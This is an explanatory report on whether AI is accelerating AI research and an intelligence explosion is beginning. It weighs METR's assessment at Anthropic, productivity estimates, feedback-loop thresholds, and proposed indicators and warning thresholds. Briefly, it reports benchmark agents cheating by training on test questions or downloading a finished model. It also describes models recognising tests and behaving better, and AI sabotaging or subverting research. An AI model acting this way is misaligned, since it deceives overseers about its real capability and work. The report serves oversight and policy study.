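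AI research has the same problem. The calculations in a training run depend on earlier ones, so extra chips allow more runs at once but can shorten each run only so far. A company also couldn't skip the sequence by trying every possible model at once, because even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models.

The researchers also have to avoid repeating each other's work and make use of each other's results. Trammell calls the methods and tools that make this possible "parallelization technology". In his model, progress depends on whichever is scarcer, the amount of research labour or the ability to use it in parallel. If a company has a million artificial researchers but can coordinate only ten thousand, the other 990,000 add nothing.

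What happens after full automation then depends on how fast parallelization technology improves:

- If it keeps up with the growth of research labour, the standard model's result still holds.
- If it improves more slowly than research labour but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, but takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

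So an r above 1 is no longer enough to show that AI can sustain an explosion on fixed inputs, though an r below 1 still means that it can't.

AI agents should be easier to coordinate than people, since a new copy starts with the same knowledge as the others and can read all their code and results. Trammell expects that far more researchers will be able to work together once AI agents replace people, but not an unlimited number. Copies of one model also share the same blind spots. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than Einstein and Niels Bohr did together. AI teams are currently much less varied than human ones, though developers may eventually be able to make them more varied.

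Trammell proposes giving larger and larger teams of agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to see when extra agents stop helping. Companies could run this experiment now. It would separate the difficulty of dividing work from the difficulty of finding new ideas, two effects that are mixed together in historical data.

The longest wait in AI research is often the main training run, which can last for months. Companies could use efficiency gains to shorten it, or put off new runs by repeatedly improving the same model, but Chan and colleagues note that nobody knows how far either approach can go. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that any lower limit on the time between AI generations rules out infinite growth. Progress could still be very fast, however, if a run took only a few weeks.

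### The wider case against an explosion

Some sceptics object to the very idea of a machine that makes itself more intelligent. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in 2017 that intelligence is always tied to a particular situation. People solve hard problems with the help of language, books, tools and each other, so a better brain alone would gain little. Chollet also pointed out that scientists already improve their own tools and methods, yet science advances at a fairly steady pace despite exponential growth in the resources going into it.

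Brains do matter, however, since a chimpanzee that grows up among people and books doesn't become an engineer. The AI researchers in an automated laboratory would also have code, chips, past results and many colleagues to draw on, so they wouldn't be brains on their own. The comparison with science is stronger, but scientific discoveries don't directly produce more scientists, whereas better algorithms let a company run more artificial researchers. Whether that feedback is enough for an intelligence explosion depends on r.

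The philosopher David Thorstad argued in 2024 that the intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim that needs much better evidence than its supporters have given. He noted that good ideas get harder to find, that a single bottleneck can hold back a whole process, and that physical limits eventually stop any exponential trend. Exponential growth in computing power has also often brought only steady gains in performance, as in chess.

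The chess example depends partly on the choice of scale, as with the Elo ratings discussed earlier. The main reply to the argument that ideas get harder to find is Forethought's uncertain estimate that r is above 1. Thorstad's other points are better arguments against very prolonged growth than against a burst that brings ten years' worth of progress in one. It is more reasonable to demand strong evidence from someone who predicts an explosion than from a government deciding whether to prepare for one.

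The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself, but in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) he estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. He argues that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest, that progress needs exponentially more resources, and that companies may need better AI just to maintain their current pace.

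Cunningham and colleagues' calculation suggests a smaller gap. They estimate that the loop would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks, made research 15% more productive. Anthropic's Claude models gained 16 points between February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. If researchers became four times as productive over that period, as Anthropic's staff reported, each point added about 9%, more than half of what the loop would need.

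But people often overestimate how much AI helps them, and Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. With those figures, the same arithmetic gives only 2% to 4% per point, so the loop would need to be about 3.5 to 7 times as strong. Naam's range is therefore plausible for the present, but it's a weaker guide to the next few years because Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising.

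Naam also expects extremely rapid progress without an explosion, but says he could be wrong. The economist Noah Smith, who published the essay, is undecided about an explosion but doubts that the answer matters much, because he thinks AI will probably become strongly superhuman at most things anyway. The answer does matter for control, because without an explosion people would have much longer to test each system along the way.

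### Which limits would last?

Some limits are physical. A chip needs time for each calculation, cells need time to grow, and no algorithm can train a model without compute. Nobody can remove these limits, but they may allow systems far more capable than today's.

Other limits depend on what researchers currently know how to do. AI could help them learn more from small experiments, coordinate larger teams, create training problems in new fields and automate more tasks. These limits may hold for years, but they are likely to weaken as AI gets better at research, when people would need them most.

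People could also keep some limits in place on purpose. A government could restrict the supply of chips, or require tests that put a minimum time between one system and the next. A company could reserve certain decisions for its staff. If people kept 10% of research tasks, output could still rise 10-fold to 370-fold under Tadepalli's formula, so the reserved tasks would have to include some that AI couldn't easily work around.

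Some obstacles are already political. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. But how much a limit on chips would slow an explosion depends on the σ that Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate. If compute and researchers are complements, extra AI labour would achieve little without new chips, but if they are substitutes, a company could keep speeding up its research with the chips it already had.

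## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

The best outside estimate is that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as they had before, and that AI was probably the main reason. But Anthropic withheld most of the evidence behind this estimate, and the public data show a smaller change. Even if the pace did double, the acceleration may not be self-sustaining, because the companies are still adding people and chips every year.

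### What the companies report

In the second quarter of 2026, engineers at Anthropic each added about eight times as much code a day as they had before 2025, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code the company accepted into its systems, Tom's Hardware reported. Anthropic said the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code without measuring their quality.

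Tom's Hardware also reported results from two of Anthropic's internal tests. On the hardest and vaguest coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In the other test, each new model tries to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. This doesn't mean Anthropic's real training runs became 52 times as fast, because engineers have presumably already found many of the savings in code they use every day.

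None of these figures measures the pace of research as a whole. In April, Anthropic wrote that AI was still "well short of" doubling the company's overall progress, and that the gains were mostly in engineering rather than research judgement. According to Benzinga (2026), the company's August risk report said research was significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic was less confident of this than before, because its models were reaching the top of the scale on its most concrete tests.

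The private version of the August report was less reassuring. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was a speed-up factor just below 2, and that the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR, which read the private version, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The wording "not yet by a factor of 2" was accurate but less informative than "about 2" would have been.

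In July 2026, OpenAI said that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, as Cunningham and colleagues note. This shows how much use grew, but not the starting share or how much research the AI coding produced.

### Why staff are poor judges of their own speed

People who use AI tools can be badly wrong about how much the tools speed them up, so asking them may not give a reliable answer. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which experienced open-source developers were randomly assigned to do some tasks with AI and some without. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them about 20% slower.

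Those tools are long out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about 2026. METR started a second trial in August 2025 to get a newer figure, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) concluded in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that its data were unreliable. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and these were probably the people it helped most. Others ran several AI agents at once, so it was hard to measure how long each task took.

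The remaining evidence comes from surveys. In one by METR (2026), technical workers said AI had made them about three times as fast but had raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for many tasks they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do.

In March 2026, Anthropic's staff gave a median estimate that AI made them four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would make AI as useful as giving every technical employee four hours for each hour that passes, including for meetings and thinking. It considers this very unlikely. METR (2026) had already found that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and the answer options were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted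 one missing answer as a "no".

### From more code to more research

METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) tried to estimate the speedup from the amount of code researchers produce instead of from self-reports. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps only with coding. Kwa uses a standard formula in which research output is the square root of the amount of code multiplied by the square root of the amount of other work. Eight times as much code then makes a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive.

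The result hardly changes if code and other work are better or worse substitutes than the formula assumes. If they are poor substitutes, extra code is worth less, but AI must have saved researchers a great deal of coding time for them to write so much of it. They can spend that time on other work, which nearly makes up for the lower value of the code.

The quality of the code matters more. Developers in the 2025 trial wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI, though Kwa calls this estimate sketchy. If the same was true at Anthropic, the increase in code, adjusted for the extra lines, was about 4.4-fold, and researchers were only about twice as productive. Researchers may also write a lot of code that is barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include a program that charts how the tasks in a project depend on each other.

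Kwa settled on an estimate that coding agents alone make researchers about 2.5 times as productive, and noted that others at METR disagreed with the assumptions. The effect on research as a whole is smaller because experiments also need compute, which AI agents don't add. With a weight of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, a 2.5-fold increase in researchers' productivity makes research about 1.7 times as fast. Doubling the pace of research would take about a 3.5-fold increase.

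### Direct tests of research skill

Coding is only part of research, and AI's performance on the rest is uneven. Cunningham and colleagues summarise recent tests by Anthropic and OpenAI, in which AI generally beat people who had between 8 and 40 hours to work on problems where the goal is to improve a score. It usually failed on complex debugging problems, where the researcher has to work out why something went wrong.

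*PostTrainBench*, from March 2026, tests a larger part of the work. It gave AI agents ten hours and one high-end chip to turn a raw language model into a useful one. The best agent's models scored 23%, compared with 51% for the versions the models' developers had trained, but on one narrow test an agent beat the developers 89% to 67%. Some agents cheated, for example by training on the test questions or downloading a finished model. The benchmark used small models and short runs, so it doesn't show whether an agent could manage a training run that takes months. The agents are also now several generations old.

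Even a good score can overstate how useful the work is. METR's *Notes* report that maintainers of real software would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that AI agents wrote and that passed the automatic tests. An AI company that relied on such agents would have to spend time finding and repairing the bad fixes.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The most thorough outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving and then tried to work out why, rather than asking how much AI helped with individual tasks.

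METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. Brinsa notes that METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models and wasn't given the chance.

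METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny gives these results for the pace since October 2025, compared with the pace between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Analysis | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
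| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

At 1.9 times the earlier pace, Anthropic made nearly two years' worth of progress in one year. METR's overall judgement was "around twice" the earlier pace, but it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. That range is wider than the confidence interval because it also allows for mistakes in the choice of method.

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been faster than its scores suggested, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. The index also covers only well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's models now score close to the maximum on many of them.

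Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably see a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, and no other change in pace. A single jump no longer fits once unreleased internal models are included. However, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace matched the data quite well. If that is right, part of the 1.9 came from a one-off gain.

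### Was AI the cause?

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but said this was substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought factors other than AI had probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. AI could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of training, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

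The public can't check the 80%. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and, as METR states at the top of its assessment, it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it did so to avoid helping other AI developers go faster, which is a sensible worry. But it means that readers have to trust METR's judgement, and METR says that much of the hidden evidence could be interpreted in more than one way. METR also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

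Anthropic's speedup may have come from a training method rather than from AI agents helping with research. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced "reasoning" models, which learn by reinforcement to work through a problem before answering. Coding agents were too weak then to be the cause. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024 but a very similar one in late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from the same method a year later. If AI agents had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, the best models in the industry should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024, and nostalgebraist sees no sign of this.

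Other data fit this account. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures and that reasoning models were improving two to three times as fast as other models. One would also expect the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers if Anthropic had been catching up with a change that others had made earlier.

METR and nostalgebraist both allow that something other than AI helped to start the acceleration, but they disagree about what has kept it going. METR's judgement deserves more weight because it had seen internal data on training methods and compute when it credited AI, and nostalgebraist had not. But on the public evidence alone, a new training method explains the timing at least as well as AI does.

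According to Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, METR also looked for bottlenecks to progress over the next twelve months and saw no evidence of significant ones, but it wasn't confident, and Anthropic removed the analysis of several specific bottlenecks. Davidson thinks the doubled pace is evidence against the most extreme view of the compute bottleneck, that extra research labour barely helps unless the supply of chips also grows faster. It isn't evidence against a bottleneck that would start to matter only when progress was several times as fast as today.

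### Are the researchers ten times as fast?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the hidden evidence, estimates a factor of about ten. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reaches this estimate in three steps.

First, AI capability grows through better software and more training compute. Training compute didn't grow faster than before, so software had to provide all of the acceleration. If each had contributed half of the earlier progress, software progress would have to triple for the total pace to double, because compute would still supply only half of the old pace and software would have to supply one and a half times the old pace. If software had contributed two thirds, its pace would have to rise to 2.5 times its old level.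 Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.

Second, researchers need compute for their experiments. If labour and compute matter equally, research output rises with the square root of labour, so researchers have to become four times as fast to double software progress and nine times as fast to triple it.

Third, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Hiring and new chips made up for this at the old pace but not at the new one, so researchers have to keep getting faster to maintain it. Cotra estimates that after several months of this, they now need a speed-up of around tenfold.

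Cotra is describing a speed-up in which everyone at Anthropic would think, read and type as if they had ten days for every day that passed. This would speed up research more than having ten times as many researchers, who would get in each other's way. If this kind of speed-up kept compounding, superintelligence would arrive within a year, by a simple extrapolation.

The steps are reasonable, but squaring a number also magnifies any error in it. The table below repeats the first two steps for different values in METR's range, assuming that software and training compute had contributed equally:

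| Overall pace | Software progress | Researchers' speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

If AI caused only 80% of a doubling, the researchers would have to be 6.8 times as fast rather than nine times as fast. With the figure for all developers, they would have to be only about three times as fast, which is close to what Kwa found from the amount of code.

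The table also explains most of the gap between Kwa's estimate that 3.5 times would be enough for a doubling and Cotra's estimate of about ten. Kwa calculated what it takes to double research output, while Cotra calculated what it takes to double the improvement in the models, about half of which comes from larger training runs that researchers don't speed up.

The second step depends on how well labour can replace experiments, a quantity, σ, that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure. Cotra's formula sets σ at 1. If σ were 2, researchers would have to be only about six times as fast to triple the pace of software progress. If σ were 0.5, they could at most double the pace, however fast they became, so AI labour couldn't fully explain a doubling.

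Cotra also assumes that progress is as hard to make as it used to be, except that easy ideas get used up. If nostalgebraist is right, a new training method made progress easier. Davidson points out that anyone who doubts AI has sped up researchers so much has to believe that each unit of research now produces more progress, unless hiring or experiments also sped up. Either a large speedup from AI or more progress per unit of research would strengthen the feedback loop.

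As a check, Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally put the speed-up from internal models at about twelve times. The agreement is striking, but the staff's figure is the kind of self-report that in 2025 was wrong even about whether AI sped work up or slowed it down. A tenfold speed-up is possible, but a range of 3 to 10 times is a fairer summary of the evidence.

### How progress can double without sustaining itself

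Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether the feedback loop is strong enough to keep speeding up by itself. They put the threshold at a 15% gain in research productivity for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and estimated that the actual gain since the launch of coding agents was about 9%.

The 15% comes from two estimates. First, algorithmic efficiency has been tripling every year while research effort has also roughly tripled, which makes the returns to research, r, about 1. Second, each tripling of efficiency adds about seven points to the index. For the next tripling to come just as quickly, those seven points have to make research about three times as productive. A gain of 15% per point compounds to close to that, but a gain of 9% per point makes research only about 1.8 times as productive, so without outside help the next tripling takes longer than the last.

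This conclusion depends heavily on numbers that nobody outside the companies knows well:

| Efficiency grows each year | Research effort grows each year | Threshold per point |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 times | 15% |
| 10 times | 3 times | 7% |
| 3 times | 9 times | 31% |

The second row uses a 2026 estimate of efficiency growth that Cunningham and colleagues list but don't use in their calculation. It covers every stage of training, whereas the figure they use covers only the first. With this estimate, a 9% gain would be above the threshold. The third row shows the result if research effort had grown much faster than they assumed. They treated the compute used to run AI for research as a small part of the total, but OpenAI's hundredfold increase suggests that this may soon be wrong.

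The 9% is uncertain as well, since it rests on the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported. METR's assessment allows a rough comparison. By dprkay's reading of METR's graph, Anthropic's index has been rising by about 29 points a year. If researchers became ten times as fast over those 29 points, as Cotra's estimate would suggest, each point made them about 8% faster. If only half of research depends on labour, each point made research as a whole about 4% more productive. So even tenfold faster researchers would leave the loop below a threshold of 15%, because the index rose so much in the same year. (This assumes that a point on Anthropic's version is worth about the same as a point on the original.)

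A loop below the threshold can still double the pace of progress. Suppose its strength is 0.5, meaning that every 1% improvement in efficiency eventually leads, through better AI, to another 0.5%. That 0.5% leads to another 0.25%, then 0.125%, and so on, so the original 1% grows to a total of 2%. Any improvement a company gets from hiring people or buying chips ends up twice as large as it would have been without AI. If staff and chips keep growing at their usual rate, algorithmic progress settles at twice its usual pace.

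But progress at that pace still depends on the company hiring more staff and buying more chips. The staff of leading AI companies has been growing two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips slightly faster. If both stopped growing, each round of improvement would be smaller than the last, and progress would slow down. Progress would keep speeding up without that growth only if the strength were above 1.

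In this model, feedback multiplies the long-run pace of progress by 1/(1 − strength). The estimates of 9% and 15% give a strength of about 0.6, which makes algorithmic progress about 2.5 times as fast as it would be without AI. This is broadly consistent with what METR found. At a strength of 0.8 the multiplier is 5, and at 0.9 it is 10, although progress would take longer to reach those speeds. The loop could produce the tenfold speed-up that Ord considers dangerous without crossing the threshold, as long as companies kept adding people and chips.

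The strength can also change quickly, because it depends partly on the share of their research budgets that companies spend on running AI, and OpenAI's figure shows that this share can grow very fast. Given the estimates Cunningham and colleagues cite for how much an AI system's quality matters, the share would have to be at least half to reach the 15% threshold.

METR found a larger speed-up than Davidson expected, and he now thinks an intelligence explosion is more likely. But he thinks it "could still go either way", mainly because a shortage of compute for experiments might not start to matter until AI has taken over much more of the work.

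## How would anyone know that it had begun?

An intelligence explosion wouldn't have an obvious start. AI would do more of the research, progress would speed up, and at some point the feedback loop would become strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. Nobody could observe that last step directly, so people would have to infer it from several imperfect measurements. Even good measurements over a few months can't show whether progress will keep accelerating. A handful of companies also hold most of the data.

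### Fourteen things to watch

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 indicators that cover how much of the research AI does, how fast AI is improving, and whether people can still oversee the work.

| Indicator | What it would help to show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on tests of AI research tasks | Whether AI could take over the work | Tests are tidier than real research, and models soon reach the top score |
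| Trials that compare people, AI, and teams of both | Whether people still add anything | Results depend on which tasks and which people take part |
| Drills in which an AI system tries to sabotage research | Whether the company's checks would catch it | A system that follows orders to misbehave may act differently from one that does so unprompted |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour | How much oversight AI needs | Models can recognise a test and behave better |
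| Fall in the compute needed for a given score | How fast AI is improving | Larger training runs can also cause a fall |
| Staff surveys | Whether AI helps capability teams more than safety teams | People misjudge their own speed |
| AI's part in major decisions | How far AI is steering the research | Staff may play down AI's role |
| How researchers spend their time | Whether they have moved from doing research to checking it | Hours don't show how careful the checking was |
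| Faults that turn up in AI's work | How much gets past human review | Reviewers may miss AI's faults more often than people's |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | How risky lighter oversight would be | Successful evasion leaves no record |
| Number of researchers and the spread in their output | Whether AI is replacing people | Companies may keep hiring until shortly before full automation |
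| Division of compute between uses | Whether AI labour is growing | Companies classify uses differently |
| Compute's share of research spending | Whether machines are replacing staff | Chip prices and larger training runs also change it |
| List of actions AI may take without approval | How much freedom AI has | Where approval is required, staff may give it without looking |

AI companies already have much of the information that would help show whether an intelligence explosion had begun. They track compute closely because they plan training runs months ahead, and their accountants know what they spend on chips and salaries. They would need new software to trace faults to AI or detect sabotage. Outsiders can estimate a few of the figures, such as the number of researchers, from public sources like LinkedIn.

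The indicators are more useful together. If AI had a growing part in major decisions and reviewers were also finding more faults in its work, that would be a stronger warning than either change alone. A second indicator can also expose a false alarm. A company may use more compute for AI labour just because the whole company is growing, but then the compute it uses to serve customers should grow as well.

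Most of these measures record automation only after it has happened. They could also change very little at the most important moment. If research tasks can't replace one another, a rise in AI's share of them from 90% to 99% raises the limit on a company's output tenfold, even though the share itself grows by only a tenth.

Companies could also present the figures misleadingly, by understating automation because they feared regulation or by publishing only the results that impress customers. Some already publish a few indicators, but these are hard to compare. Chan and colleagues note in their later paper on intelligence explosions that Anthropic reported AI completing 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Google said that AI plays some part in almost all work that involves writing code. Both statements could be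 true whether the companies are at the same stage of automation or at very different ones.

### Where the research budget goes

Those indicators mostly measure how much AI is doing. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies for data that would help show whether the feedback loop can sustain itself. They most want to know how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, how companies split research spending between people, experiments and AI labour, and what share of technical advances AI makes.

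Knowing how fast algorithmic efficiency grows would narrow the estimates of r, the returns to research. Published estimates of this growth run from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, and many leading companies stopped disclosing the compute behind their initial training runs in 2024. A single figure from each company could mislead, because the growth rate depends on model size and a company could report whichever size suited it. Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Cunningham and colleagues cite, put the growth at 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest.

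How a company splits its spending matters because it shows how much each input contributes to research effort. If the company spends its budget well and AI labour accounts for 30% of it, 1% more AI labour should add about 0.3% to research effort. Suppose that in one year a company triples its staff and experiments, runs 30 times as much AI labour, and triples its algorithmic efficiency. If AI labour accounts for 1% of the budget, research effort has grown about threefold and r is 0.98. If it accounts for 30%, research effort has grown about sixfold and r is only 0.61.

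The loop is nevertheless much stronger in the second case, because better AI improves a much larger part of the research. To sustain itself, the loop needs a strength of at least 1. With Cunningham and colleagues' other figures, and the highest estimate they cite for how much an AI system's quality matters, its strength is about 0.02 in the first case and 0.36 in the second. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the real share.

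A company could make the share look smaller by counting its agents' work as product development. Even an accurate figure could overstate how much the agents contribute, since a company that overrates its agents will spend too much on them.

To calculate AI's share of technical advances, which seems like the most direct measure, somebody has to decide who gets credit for each one. That is hard when a researcher picks the question and AI agents run fifty experiments to find the answer. A simple count of advances would also give a small efficiency gain the same weight as a new training method.

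Tests of judgement could fill part of this gap. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers, Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. This is useful evidence about how well models choose a next step, but much less so about how well they choose a problem to work on for a year.

Companies could also find out whether a shortage of chips would hold back the loop. They could give research teams random amounts of staff and compute and compare the results. That would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI agents in place of the staff. An even cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would be opinions rather than experimental results, but they would still be new information.

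### The time between generations

Ord suggests that governments could require leading companies to report their generation times, meaning how long each system takes to produce its replacement. If these times were falling, the loop would be getting faster. If they stopped falling, growth might be about to level off at a steady rate, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains. Test scores and spending figures don't show whether generation times are falling.

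It isn't obvious where one generation of AI systems ends and the next begins. A company might train a new model every six months, improve it every two weeks in between, and rewrite the software around it every day. It could report the six-month interval and leave out the cycles that were getting shorter. Release dates would be a poor substitute, because a company may use a system in its own research long before selling it. A more informative report would include when the company began training each system, when its researchers started using it, when they replaced it, and how much better the replacement was.

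### Warning thresholds

The leading companies have set their own warning thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind wordings below date from 2025, and Anthropic's dates from July 2026.

| Policy | Threshold | What someone has to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI | The pace of progress and its cause |
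| OpenAI, "High" level | AI that helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | How much AI helps each researcher |
| OpenAI, "Critical" level | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Research skill, or generation time |
| Google DeepMind | AI that could significantly accelerate AI development | The pace of progress, with no number attached |

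A company could reach one of these thresholds and be far from another. If its rate of progress had doubled, it would be at Anthropic's threshold but well short of the fivefold speedup in OpenAI's Critical level. OpenAI's High level is the hardest to test directly, because it would be impractical to hire thousands of engineers as assistants and compare their help with the AI's.

The choice of baseline matters as much as the multiple. In March 2026, Anthropic's policy, as quoted by Chan, Padarath and colleagues, still referred to compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". The July version uses the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much as its baseline. If a new training method had already doubled a company's rate of progress in 2024, as seems to have happened at OpenAI, twice the new rate would be four times the old one. The change of baseline probably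 matters less for Anthropic, whose models showed no such jump that year.

The companies also promised different responses. OpenAI's 2025 policy called for stronger security at the High level and a halt to further development at the Critical level until the company had worked out adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind recommended strong security. Anthropic's threshold is an early warning, so a company can cross it while the risk of catastrophe is still low.

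Anthropic and OpenAI now publish figures on productivity and on AI's role in their research. But neither has proposed a value at which those figures would trigger limits, as *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out.

### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

In February 2026, Anthropic judged that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. The models had reached the top scores on its tests, so the tests were no longer very informative, and Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded in May that this evidence was inadequate. Anthropic's argument also addressed only whether its models could fully automate research, but AI could speed up research a great deal before that point.

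METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the company's evidence. It agreed because its own tests suggested that the model couldn't do such research, and because nobody had publicly reported that it could.

Anthropic's next risk report, in August, rated the risk "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) says the company gave this rating with noticeably less conviction than before. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* reports that, in the private version METR read, Anthropic thought its speed-up estimate of just under 2x was more likely to be too high than too low.

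Mowshowitz reports that the published estimates then rose from at least 1.5 times in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's assessment, to about 1.7 times in the documentation for a Haiku model and about 1.9 times once METR had included newer internal models.

In early November, Anthropic told investors in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The next day, Cotra argued that Anthropic had crossed it.

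AI only has to be a plausible cause of the acceleration, and METR's guess that AI caused most of it easily meets that condition. These positions therefore differ mainly over whether a measured speed-up of 1.9 counts as 2. By Cotra's account, the threshold also covers acceleration that Anthropic expects but hasn't yet observed, so a figure of 1.9 that was still rising could be enough. That makes Cotra's reading more natural, although METR also thought the true figure could be as low as 1.3.

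Nobody can currently measure the speed-up precisely enough to settle this. METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. If future intervals are as wide in proportion, a company that acts as soon as the interval includes 2 would act at a central estimate of about 1.4, while one that waits until the whole interval is above 2 would act at about 2.5. The choice between these rules matters far more than the gap between 1.9 and 2, and a threshold of "twice as fast" doesn't specify which rule to use. For now, Anthropic both wrote the threshold and chooses how to apply it.

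### Why outsiders would find out late

Companies use their strongest systems internally first, so AI could take over much of the research before anyone outside had seen the systems doing it. Anthropic's acceleration, for example, could look like a single jump rather than a lasting change of pace to someone who saw only its public models. Tests by outsiders are also becoming less informative. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) tested public models and found that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

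Even when outsiders get access, their findings take time to reach the public. METR published its view of the 15 July models 16 weeks after that date. If Anthropic had been progressing at twice its old pace, it would have made as much progress in those 16 weeks as it used to make in about 32.

Evaluators also depend on the company's permission. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to remove passages or block publication, but did neither.

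For the November assessment, METR had much more access and the right to disclose whether its findings depended on anything Anthropic removed. It used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they can't judge whether it supports METR's conclusions.

Inspections can cover more than one company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. But this was a pilot, and the companies took part voluntarily.

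Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not. After METR's assessment, he also backed a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic so that legislators could read the full version.

### What the law requires

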